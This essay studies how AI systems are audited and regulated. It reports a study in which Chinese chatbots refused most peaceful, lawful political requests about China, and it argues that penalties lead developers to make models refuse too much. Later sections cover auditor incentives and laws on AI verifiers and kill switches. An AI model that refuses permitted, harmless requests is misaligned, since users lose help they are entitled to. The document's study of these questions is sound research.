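A model may refuse political questions because it is cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by changing only the country in a request. They used four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two small models that anyone can download.

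The researchers wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as pensions and election rules. Each came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Half asked for help organising other people, for example for a petition or a strike, and half asked for help with research or writing by one person. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. All the requests were peaceful and lawful.

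| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place | Individual writing | Organising others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 32.6% | 59.7% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 15.0% |

The table gives the share of English requests that the models explicitly refused. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the requests were otherwise identical.

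Among Chinese models, a request to organise people also raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while opposition to the government raised it by 15. They refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests for individual criticism of it. For non-political events, such as a book drive for a library, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 points.

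This resembles what earlier researchers found on Chinese social media, where censors left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. Protesting is safer in a crowd than alone, so a message that others will join threatens the government more than a complaint does. The American models showed the same pattern more weakly, with an increase of 14.5 points for organising.

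In Chinese, the language most users of these services speak, the effect of organising was almost the same as in English, at 29 points, but the gap between China and a foreign country fell from about 62 points to about 20. This is partly because the models deflected more often, for example by sending the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Deflections made up 23% of their answers in Chinese and 2% in English. When Liu and colleagues counted deflections as failures to help, the gap in Chinese grew, though it stayed smaller than in English. An auditor who counts only refusals would therefore miss many cases where the user got no help. The 5% limit would give developers a reason to prefer deflection, but the study didn't test this explanation.

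Another comparison in the same study was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models are stricter than American ones by a wider margin on harmful political requests than on equally harmful requests about other subjects. The margin was 18 points wider, but about a quarter of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups gave a difference at least as large. The extra gap disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The experiments that change one feature of a request are much more convincing than this comparison.

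### Whether the test is the cause

Neither study shows that the filing test produced the refusals, and both acknowledge this. Chinese and American models differ in their training data, their developers' choices and the rules they have to meet. Changing "Toronto" to "Suzhou" shows that a model treats China differently, but doesn't show why.

Training data is the main rival explanation. Models learn from text that includes Chinese state media, and decades of censorship have removed much other text. In UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web they learn from*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who worked on the research it describes, explains that states shape the information environment, which then shapes training data and models' answers. This can affect models that never took the Chinese test. Osmonbekov's (2026) *‘Multi-part case study on China’s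 media’* describes research in which the answers of two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, were more favourable to Beijing when the conversation was in Chinese instead of English.

Pan and Xu tried to rule out training data as the cause by asking the same questions in English. All the models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less on 30 less sensitive questions than on the full set, so weak technology doesn't explain the pattern. These checks make it unlikely that training data explains the whole difference, since missing text would more naturally lead to wrong answers than to polite refusals. But they don't show how much each cause contributes.

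In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused 23 points more often when a request concerned China, perhaps because organising a protest there could endanger the user. As a rough adjustment, if the same caution accounts for 23 of the 62 points among Chinese models, about 39 remain. That remainder still combines the effects of regulation, training data and company policy.

Companies also respond differently to the same rules. In Pan and Xu's study, refusal rates among Chinese models ranged from 10% to 60%. ChatGLM had the lowest rate, and the version tested was based on a release from before the rules took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation having raised refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made its developers less inclined to censor it. Comparing the same model before and after the rules would give stronger evidence than one older model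 from a different developer.

There is some evidence that companies changed their practices. The Hangzhou company altered its model because the model had failed the test, though this account comes from a single anonymous source. The CAC reported that during an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and that companies including 360 made their systems better at blocking politically sensitive content. The regulator has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success, and it published no measurements to support these claims.

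According to a US government memo reported in July 2025, each new version of the Chinese models it examined showed more signs of censorship. *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gives no figures for this finding. The memo comes from a government competing with China in AI, and later versions could have become more censored for reasons other than the test.

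Comparing successive versions of DeepSeek would be better, but Pan and Xu and Liu and colleagues each tested only one version. DeepSeek released its first model in November 2023, after the filing rule took effect, so the comparison could show only whether the company became stricter under the rule. The new standard's start date doesn't separate versions made before and after the 5% limit either, because a technical document had already introduced that limit in February 2024. A researcher could still ask versions from before and after that month the same questions. If the limit worked, refusals of ordinary questions should have fallen while refusals of forbidden ones stayed high.

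### Why developers may refuse too much

The Chinese models refused 42% of requests to help one person criticise a government, even though two-thirds of those requests concerned a foreign or invented place. Confusing criticism with organising doesn't explain the refusals, because three of the four models recognised individual criticism 95% of the time when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify requests instead of helping with them. The fourth, Doubao, sometimes refused even to classify.

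A more likely explanation is that the CAC can fine a company or shut it down for a forbidden answer, while a needless refusal usually loses the company only a little of the user's goodwill. Suppose a punished answer costs the company $10,000 and a needless refusal costs it $1. The company should refuse any question where the chance of punishment is above 1 in 10,000, even though nearly all of those questions are harmless. If the rules are vague, more questions will seem that risky to the company.

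Chinese censors have tolerated complaints on social media partly because the government can learn about corrupt officials and failed policies from them. A chatbot company gains nothing from this information but would be penalized for a mistake. Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when an intermediary removes too much because it is liable only for removing too little.

Some of the resulting refusals have little to do with politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The 5% limit on refusals should discourage such mistakes, but only if the must-answer bank includes questions that would reveal them. The limit also matters mainly when a company has to pass an assessment, whereas the company can be punished for a forbidden answer at any time after release.

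This explanation is plausible but unproven. Liu and colleagues point out that training a model to avoid other kinds of harm could also make it overly cautious about political requests, and that its training data may have the same effect. Their experiment can't separate these causes. Internal company documents on why engineers set a filter at a particular level would help test the explanation, as would a change in penalties that affected some companies earlier than others.

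### Models that anyone can download

Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so people abroad can run them without using the developers' own services. These copies retain refusals learned in training, which are part of the weights, but not the keyword filters that run on the developers' servers.

Developers seem to use both censorship built into the model and separate filters. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, much of the censorship vanished, but some remained. The standard gives developers a reason to build at least part of the censorship into the model, because its 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any further processing. A filter that deletes bad answers afterwards doesn't help a model pass that part of the test.

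In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two downloadable models refused an average of 37% of requests about China and 22% of those about other places. This is weak evidence about Chinese restrictions, because one of the two models was Meta's Llama and the published figures combine them.

A company abroad that builds a product on a Chinese model's weights may pass on restrictions that its users know nothing about. Pan and Xu mention such concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists based on Alibaba's Qwen. The company can retrain the model to change its answers, but first it has to notice what is missing, and a refusal is easier to notice than a fluent answer that omits the main fact.

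## An experiment in India on who chooses and pays the auditor

Chinese officials run their own tests on a chatbot before its public release, while New York relies on private auditors whom employers choose and pay. An auditor who upsets a client may therefore lose the next contract. Credit rating agencies and financial auditors usually face the same conflict of interest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator randomly selected about half of a group of factories and stopped them from choosing their own auditors. The experiment did not involve AI, but it gives stronger causal evidence on auditors' incentives than any of the AI cases above.

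### An audit that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting factories to get an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons and measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases. The report goes to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

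To keep auditors honest, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said this system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile mill cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

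The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most of the plants were textile factories. The lottery placed 233 plants in a new system and left 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but the engineers came unannounced.

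In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. This kept the average fee at 45,000 rupees.

### Readings just below the limit

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems.

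The legal limit for dust in boiler gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7% as above it. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

Honest readings can cluster just below a limit if plants clean up only as much as the law requires, or if the government set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. In either case, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just below the limit than to take a measurement.

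| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all eight pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, the auditors' errors mostly favoured the plants. An honest auditor and an honest engineer can disagree about a particular plant because pollution varies from day to day, but those differences should go in both directions.

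Better auditors joining the new system is unlikely to explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once in the second year and behaved differently in each. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firms over the two years, the share of readings within the limit was 18 percentage points lower in the new system. This also makes it unlikely that the auditors reported more honestly just because they had more money or knew that researchers were watching them.

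### Which plants polluted less

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups. To combine pollutants with different units, Duflo and colleagues expressed each reading in standard deviations. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with a confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

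A few very dirty plants in the old system account for much of the difference. The estimate falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. They argue against capping them, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. The effect on emissions is therefore less certain than the effect on the auditors' honesty.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Plants near the limit hardly changed, and the reductions came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

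Suppose that a plant would lose $50,000 if the regulator disconnected its power, and that cleaning up would cost $20,000. Suppose also that the regulator learns the plant's true emissions 20% of the time with a lenient auditor and 80% of the time with an honest one. If the plant is slightly over the limit and has a 10% risk of disconnection once the regulator knows, switching to an honest auditor raises its expected penalty from $1,000 to $4,000, which is still less than the cost of cleaning up. For a plant far over the limit, with a 70% risk, the expected penalty rises from $7,000 to $28,000, so cleaning up becomes cheaper than polluting.

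In Becker's terms, the experiment raised the probability of detection for every plant, but the penalty was large only for the worst polluters. Honest auditors might therefore have much less effect under New York's hiring law, which has no pass mark and leaves any penalty for a biased tool to other laws.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. These estimates leave out some of the plants' costs. In a companion experiment, the team tested an alternative in which the regulator sent its own inspectors more often. According to the project summary on Grantome, that approach was costly because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up.

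### Which part of the reform worked

The new system changed the auditor's appointment, pay and supervision together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who earns a higher fee can still write false reports if nobody remeasures the readings. If engineers remeasure the readings but plants still choose the auditor, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient.

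The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while reported pollution in the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could also have contributed.

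An Italian reform provides better evidence on the effect of who appoints the auditor. Local governments chose their own auditors until a 2011 law introduced random assignment. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the change took effect in each municipality when its existing auditor's term expired. This let researchers compare municipalities that already had a randomly assigned auditor with those still waiting for one.

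Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that municipalities ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt after the change, mainly because they raised more in taxes. The improvement was largest where mayors had previously had the most opportunity to influence their auditors, which supports the Gujarat result. It was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so a lottery may lose some of the benefit if the independent auditors it selects are less expert than those they replace.

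South Korea's experience with company accounts is less encouraging. Ji's *Four Years of Accounting Reform* explains that large companies that have chosen their own auditor for six years must accept one from the regulator for the next three. Fees rose sharply under this rule. Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* describes a study in which companies' accounts looked less manipulated in the year before an assigned auditor arrived. Companies replied that the prospect of any new auditor would have had this effect.

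South Korea's regulator was already assigning auditors to selected companies before that rule. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) found no sign that these auditors did better work than auditors whom companies chose themselves. If the regulator picked companies with suspicious accounts, their auditors had a harder job, which could hide a benefit of assignment. The researchers also had to judge quality from indirect signs, such as the hours an auditor worked, because nobody can remeasure a company's profits as an engineer can remeasure dust. Still, the Korean results are a reason not to assume that assignment by a regulator is enough.

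Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. The new scheme also included the set fee and the remeasurement, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that assign environmental auditors at random but leave the fees to later guidelines. The rules also still list audits assigned by a project's owner, so it is unclear how completely they end the old arrangement.

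### How AI audits differ

Remeasurement worked in Gujarat because the auditors and the engineers used the same procedure at the same outlet, and the law set a numerical limit. AI safety has no agreed way to measure. Suppose one auditor concludes that a model won't help users build a weapon, and a second auditor gets that help by asking different questions. The first may have been lenient, or the second may be more skilled. A regulator could have the second team repeat the first auditor's exact test, which would expose invented results but would not reveal that the auditor had chosen an easy test.

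A factory also changes little in the ten days after an audit, while a developer can replace a model in that time. So both teams would need to test a saved copy of the same version, and someone would have to verify that customers receive that version.

The number of companies and auditors also matters. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but there are only a few frontier developers and few outsiders with the skills to audit them. If only three auditors are qualified, a developer that is randomly assigned one has a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient. Auditors may also hope to work for the developer later, which would give them a reason to be lenient even if someone else pays their fee.

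Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors could be assigned to complicated companies for longer than a year, because learning how such a company works takes time. In an MIT News article (2013), Andrew Metrick, a finance professor at Yale, proposed assigning auditors at random for five years at a time. This would preserve some expertise, but it would also give the auditor and the company longer to become friendly.

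Vendors of hiring software resemble Gujarat's factories more than frontier developers do, because there are many of them and their auditors mostly calculate one ratio from existing data. New York could assign auditors by lottery, pay them from a common fund and have a second team recalculate a random sample of the ratios from the original records. It could also run its own experiment by introducing the system for half of the employers first.

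### Paying auditors for what they catch

Independent auditors may still do a superficial job because it is cheaper. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses game theory to study how a government should pay auditors of AI companies when it can't tell careful auditors from cursory ones.

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors, and the government sets the auditors' pay. Each auditor first chooses between a cursory audit, which catches nothing, and a careful one, which costs 1 unit more and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. The AI companies see which kind of auditor they face and then decide whether to take safety precautions. Skipping precautions helps a company reach the market first but creates a risk of disaster. An unsafe company must slow down if the auditor catches it, so a careful auditor can make precautions worthwhile.

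Bova and colleagues prefer what they call vigilant incentives to the more obvious scheme of paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Under vigilant incentives, the government pays for every audit but takes the money back if the auditor misses that a company is unsafe. With a payment of 1.2 units, the auditor's profits are as follows.

| What the companies do | Bounty, careful audit | Bounty, cursory audit | Vigilant pay, careful audit | Vigilant pay, cursory audit |
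|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take precautions only when the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Companies that can recognise a careful auditor learn to behave as in the first row. Because its audits deter unsafe behaviour, a careful auditor under the bounty spends 1 unit, catches nobody and loses money. Auditors then stop investing, and the companies go back to skipping precautions.

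A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 3 units, a careful auditor would earn 0.6 × 3 − 1, or 0.8, as long as the companies never took precautions. But once the companies responded to the better audits by taking precautions, the auditor would lose 1 unit again. Bounties can work in the short run, when unsafe behaviour is common, but they give nobody a reason to prepare for the next generation of models.

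In the first row, the careful auditor earns 0.2 units (1.2 − 1) under vigilant pay. The cursory auditor earns nothing, because its client skips precautions and the government takes the payment back. Careful auditing is therefore the better choice as long as the payment exceeds its extra cost. In the second row, where companies always take precautions, a cursory auditor keeps the full 1.2 units, so auditors become complacent and some unsafe behaviour returns.

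Bova and colleagues also found that when the two kinds of pay were combined, making even 20% of the money a bounty destroyed the market for careful audits, while 10% did not. With 20% in bounties, the part paid for vigilance falls to 0.96 units, just below the extra cost of a careful audit. With 10%, it is 1.08 units. A larger total payment should therefore allow a larger bounty, so these percentages are not general limits.

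The argument against bounties depends on the companies knowing how good their auditor is. If they often guessed wrong, a careful auditor would catch some of them and earn bounties. Vigilant pay also helps less when the model has 10 AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier, than when it has 50.

The biggest practical problem is that the government has to discover what the auditors missed. The table assumes it always does, but if it discovers only some of the failures, a cursory auditor keeps the payment whenever the government misses one. A payment of 1.2 units then makes careful auditing worthwhile only if the government discovers more than 83% of the failures. With a payment of 5 units, 20% would be enough, but such a large payment also makes auditors invest where the risks are low, which may slow down companies for little benefit.

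Gujarat's regulator could discover auditors' failures by sending engineers to repeat the measurements. The accuracy bonus also avoided the problem with bounties, because an auditor could earn as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one.

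## American laws and bills on licensed AI auditors

American lawmakers who want outside checks on AI have mostly let developers choose their auditors but tried to control who may work as one. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, took the choice of auditor away from the factories. The American lawmakers prefer to use independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to verify AI developers. California and Connecticut have legislated for IVOs, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire one.

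### Private verifiers with a public licence

Supporters of IVOs see two weaknesses in ordinary regulation: officials understand the most capable models less well than the companies that build them, and a detailed rule written this year may not fit next year's models. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets". The government decides on an outcome, for example that a model must not help a novice build a biological weapon, and licenses private regulators to work out how to test for it. Each developer must choose one of these regulators and pay it for oversight. A regulator that does its job badly can lose its licence.

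Under the IVO model, the law sets the required result and leaves the method to the verifier. New York's hiring law instead prescribes a calculation but doesn't require a tool to reach any particular result.

Fathom, a non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, wrote a model law based on a similar proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. In Fathom's version, developers choose whether to take part, and those that do get some protection from lawsuits. Scholl also notes, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could penalise a client without losing its business, whereas Fathom's verifiers can only withhold certification, which costs them the client's fees.

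### What California enacted

California's main IVO law, SB 813, changed a great deal in the legislature. In the first version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a rewritten version on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, describes a version with similar liability protection and says that the bill failed.

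The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that does hire one may pay it a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The bill no longer includes the presumption of reasonable care, and the fact that an audit took place is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A legal summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the exact meaning unclear.

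The state's Government Operations Agency must write the rules for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. SB 813 lists six things those rules must take into account, including conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The list doesn't include harm from a model the IVO had approved, although the agency could treat such harm as a sign of incompetence. SB 813 also sets no safety outcomes for developers to meet, so California has adopted Hadfield and Clark's private verifiers without the public standard meant to keep them in check.

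A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition may exclude a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, if no state law requires one. A firm could also try to avoid registering by describing its work as research or advice.

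An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but the agency must first give it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law treats accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting its requirements on independence and reporting, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). It directs only state agencies, not developers. It moves the deadlines for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and for opening the register from January 2029 to December 2027. It also asks for expert advice on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside developers' offices and having IVOs verify a "kill switch" for frontier models.

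The advice came out in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names Hadfield as one of the four experts who gave it. The report recommends that the state set safety standards and require independent verification, the two parts of the regulatory-markets idea that SB 813 lacks. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license verifiers, revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or expertise, and consider assigning verifiers to developers itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings.

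None of this is law. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

### Connecticut and the bill in Congress

Connecticut's law, passed in May 2026, lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs for a pilot lasting several years. The state sets the safety outcomes, and companies can choose to have an IVO verify that their products meet them. A certificate helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it from liability, so Connecticut's law is closer to Fathom's original idea than California's. Virginia has only ordered a study of the IVO approach.

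The federal proposal began as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, license IVOs to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. An IVO that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could then ask a court to intervene.

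In July, the two representatives introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, says the bill holds companies and verifiers to one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier's work proved inadequate in practice. This is closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea than California's list of grounds is, because a verifier's licence would depend partly on what happens after it approves a model.

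Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws. Without a binding standard, two competent verifiers could disagree about whether the same precautions are adequate, and a developer would have reason to look for the verifier who would approve them.

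| Law or proposal | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the verifier | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, first version | No | The developer | Courts presume that it took reasonable care |
| SB 813, as enacted | No | The developer, at a fee that can't depend on the result | Courts can consider the audit |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Some help in court |
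| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, for the largest frontier developers | Typically the developer, from licensed IVOs | It meets its legal duty |
| California's November proposals | Yes, for large frontier developers | The developer pays, but the state might choose | It would meet its legal duty |

### When legal protection is worth more than the audit

Protection in court is one part of G, the gain from passing a check. Ignoring the other parts, a voluntary audit pays for itself if

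A < s × (w₀ − w₁) × D

Here A is the cost of the audit, including any repairs the verifier requires, and s is the chance of a lawsuit in a given year. The developer's chance of losing is w₀ without the audit and w₁ with it, and D is the damages it would pay if it lost.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of facing a $100 million lawsuit. Without an audit, it would lose half the time.

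| Effect of the audit in court | Chance of losing | Expected damages per year | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 50% | $5.0 million | – |
| The court considers it (SB 813 as enacted) | 45% | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| The court presumes reasonable care (first version) | 20% | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |

If the audit costs $1 million, the developer would buy it under the first version of SB 813 but not under the enacted law, unless customers or insurers also reward it. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how much weight a California court will give to an audit.

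The stronger protection gives developers no legal reason to pay for a strict verifier, because a presumption that comes with any certificate is worth $3 million whether the verifier was strict or lenient. The enacted law offers less protection, but more of it depends on the quality of the audit, since a claimant's lawyer can more easily argue that the audit was superficial and deserves little weight.

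An audit can also weaken the developer's legal position. AB 1405 requires the auditor to list each deficiency it finds, describe corrective measures where appropriate, and keep the records for at least ten years. A claimant who obtains the report could use it to show that the company knew about a problem. In the same example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the audit reveals a fault that the developer then fails to fix, and that the report would raise the developer's chance of losing a case to 80%. Its expected damages rise to $5.2 million, more than if it had never commissioned the audit.

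The developer could avoid this by fixing the fault, which is the purpose of the law. It could also ask for a narrower audit or no audit, much as an employer in New York can avoid a bad result by not commissioning an audit.

Legal protection is a particularly weak incentive against catastrophes. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, it could pay only a tenth of it. Protection from the other nine-tenths is worth nothing to its owners, so they would undervalue an audit that reduced the risk of such damage. Fathom similarly thinks that checks for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, should be compulsory, and that voluntary verification suits risks of injury and property damage.

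### Competition among verifiers

A developer that must have an audit can still look for a lenient verifier. Suppose a careful verifier charges $2 million and requires $5 million of repairs, while a lenient one charges $1 million and requires $1 million of repairs. The careful audit costs the developer $5 million more, so it will choose that audit only if the certificate is worth at least $5 million more to customers, courts or insurers. Competition can raise quality if those groups can tell good verifiers from bad ones, but it will mostly reward low prices and easy tests if the law treats every licensed verifier's certificate as equal.

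Scholl compares this situation with that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. When an agency's staff thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, as it would certify IVOs. The penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while an agency that refused the business would have lost its market share at once.

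The comparison fits the incentives of IVOs well, but the buyers may differ. Someone buying a building usually wants it to meet the fire code. Scholl argues that some buyers of AI would prefer a product with minimal oversight, because they would get useful features while others bore much of the risk. A reputation for leniency might then do a verifier very little harm.

The threat of losing a licence should counter this, and Fathom relies on it. Suppose an IVO expects its licence to bring $30 million in future profit, and that being lenient would bring in an extra $3 million this year. Leniency is profitable unless it raises the chance of losing the licence that year by more than 10 percentage points. Catastrophes are rare, so a regulator that waits for one would usually discover bad work much too late. To find it sooner, the regulator would need to repeat some of the tests itself, but neither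 California law requires it to. SB 813 requires an IVO to report annually on its methods, funding and governance, but not on how often its findings were right.

A government may also hesitate to use its power. According to Scholl, the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of only $745,000. Scholl also says that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. A state with at most five approved IVOs could have the same difficulty.

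Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. This is a serious problem for Fathom's model, but only if winning clients is the main reward for good work. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors could not win clients but still earned more for accurate readings. A regulator could assign developers to verifiers by lottery and pay verifiers more if other experts could reproduce their findings, although AI tests are harder to repeat than dust measurements.

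Fathom says a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. But the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom welcomed a month and a half after the discussion draft, combines compulsory audits with competing verifiers.

Freedman has also argued that independent verifiers working to public standards could "insulate the facts" from political choices about what to do with them. Scholl replies that solid evidence of safety hasn't kept vaccines out of politics. Separating testing from political decisions can still help, because a verifier that only reports what a model can do has less reason to slant its findings than one that must also decide whether to block it. But the government still decides who gets a licence and could use that power to pressure verifiers.

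### Insurance as an alternative

The Institute for Law and AI shares Scholl's concern about who selects and pays the verifier, but it proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then have their own money at stake when they assess risk.

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim, an expected cost of $10 million a year. An insurer that charges only $6 million to win the developer's business will lose $4 million a year on average, whereas a lenient auditor keeps its fee whether or not an accident follows. An insurer that will knowingly undercharge is therefore harder to find than a lenient auditor. If a precaution costing $3 million a year halves the risk, the fair premium falls by $5 million, so the developer has reason to take it.

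Insurers would still need someone to examine the models, and might hire the same specialists who would otherwise work for IVOs. But those specialists would then have a client who wants an accurate answer.

Insurance works less well for harms that have never happened. An insurer has no past claims to help it estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and one that guesses too low may collect premiums for many years before anyone finds out. It also can't lose more than the policy limit or its own capital. In the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster, an insurer that sold a $1 billion policy would have little more reason than the developer to worry about the full damage. A law could combine the two approaches, and Fathom already counts access to insurance as one of the benefits that might attract companies to voluntary verification.

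### Which objections the California laws answer

California's two laws deal with several conflicts of interest in detail, but leave out the one that worries both critics most.

| Problem | Rule in the enacted laws | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for a good result | An IVO's fee can't depend on its findings | A developer can give the next contract to someone else |
| Auditors who assess their own work | They may not audit anything they materially helped to design or run | They can recommend changes and assess them the following year |
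| Staff who move between the two sides | Developers' former staff must wait 12 months before auditing what they worked on, and auditors can't discuss jobs with a client during an audit | An auditor can take a job with the client after the audit ends |
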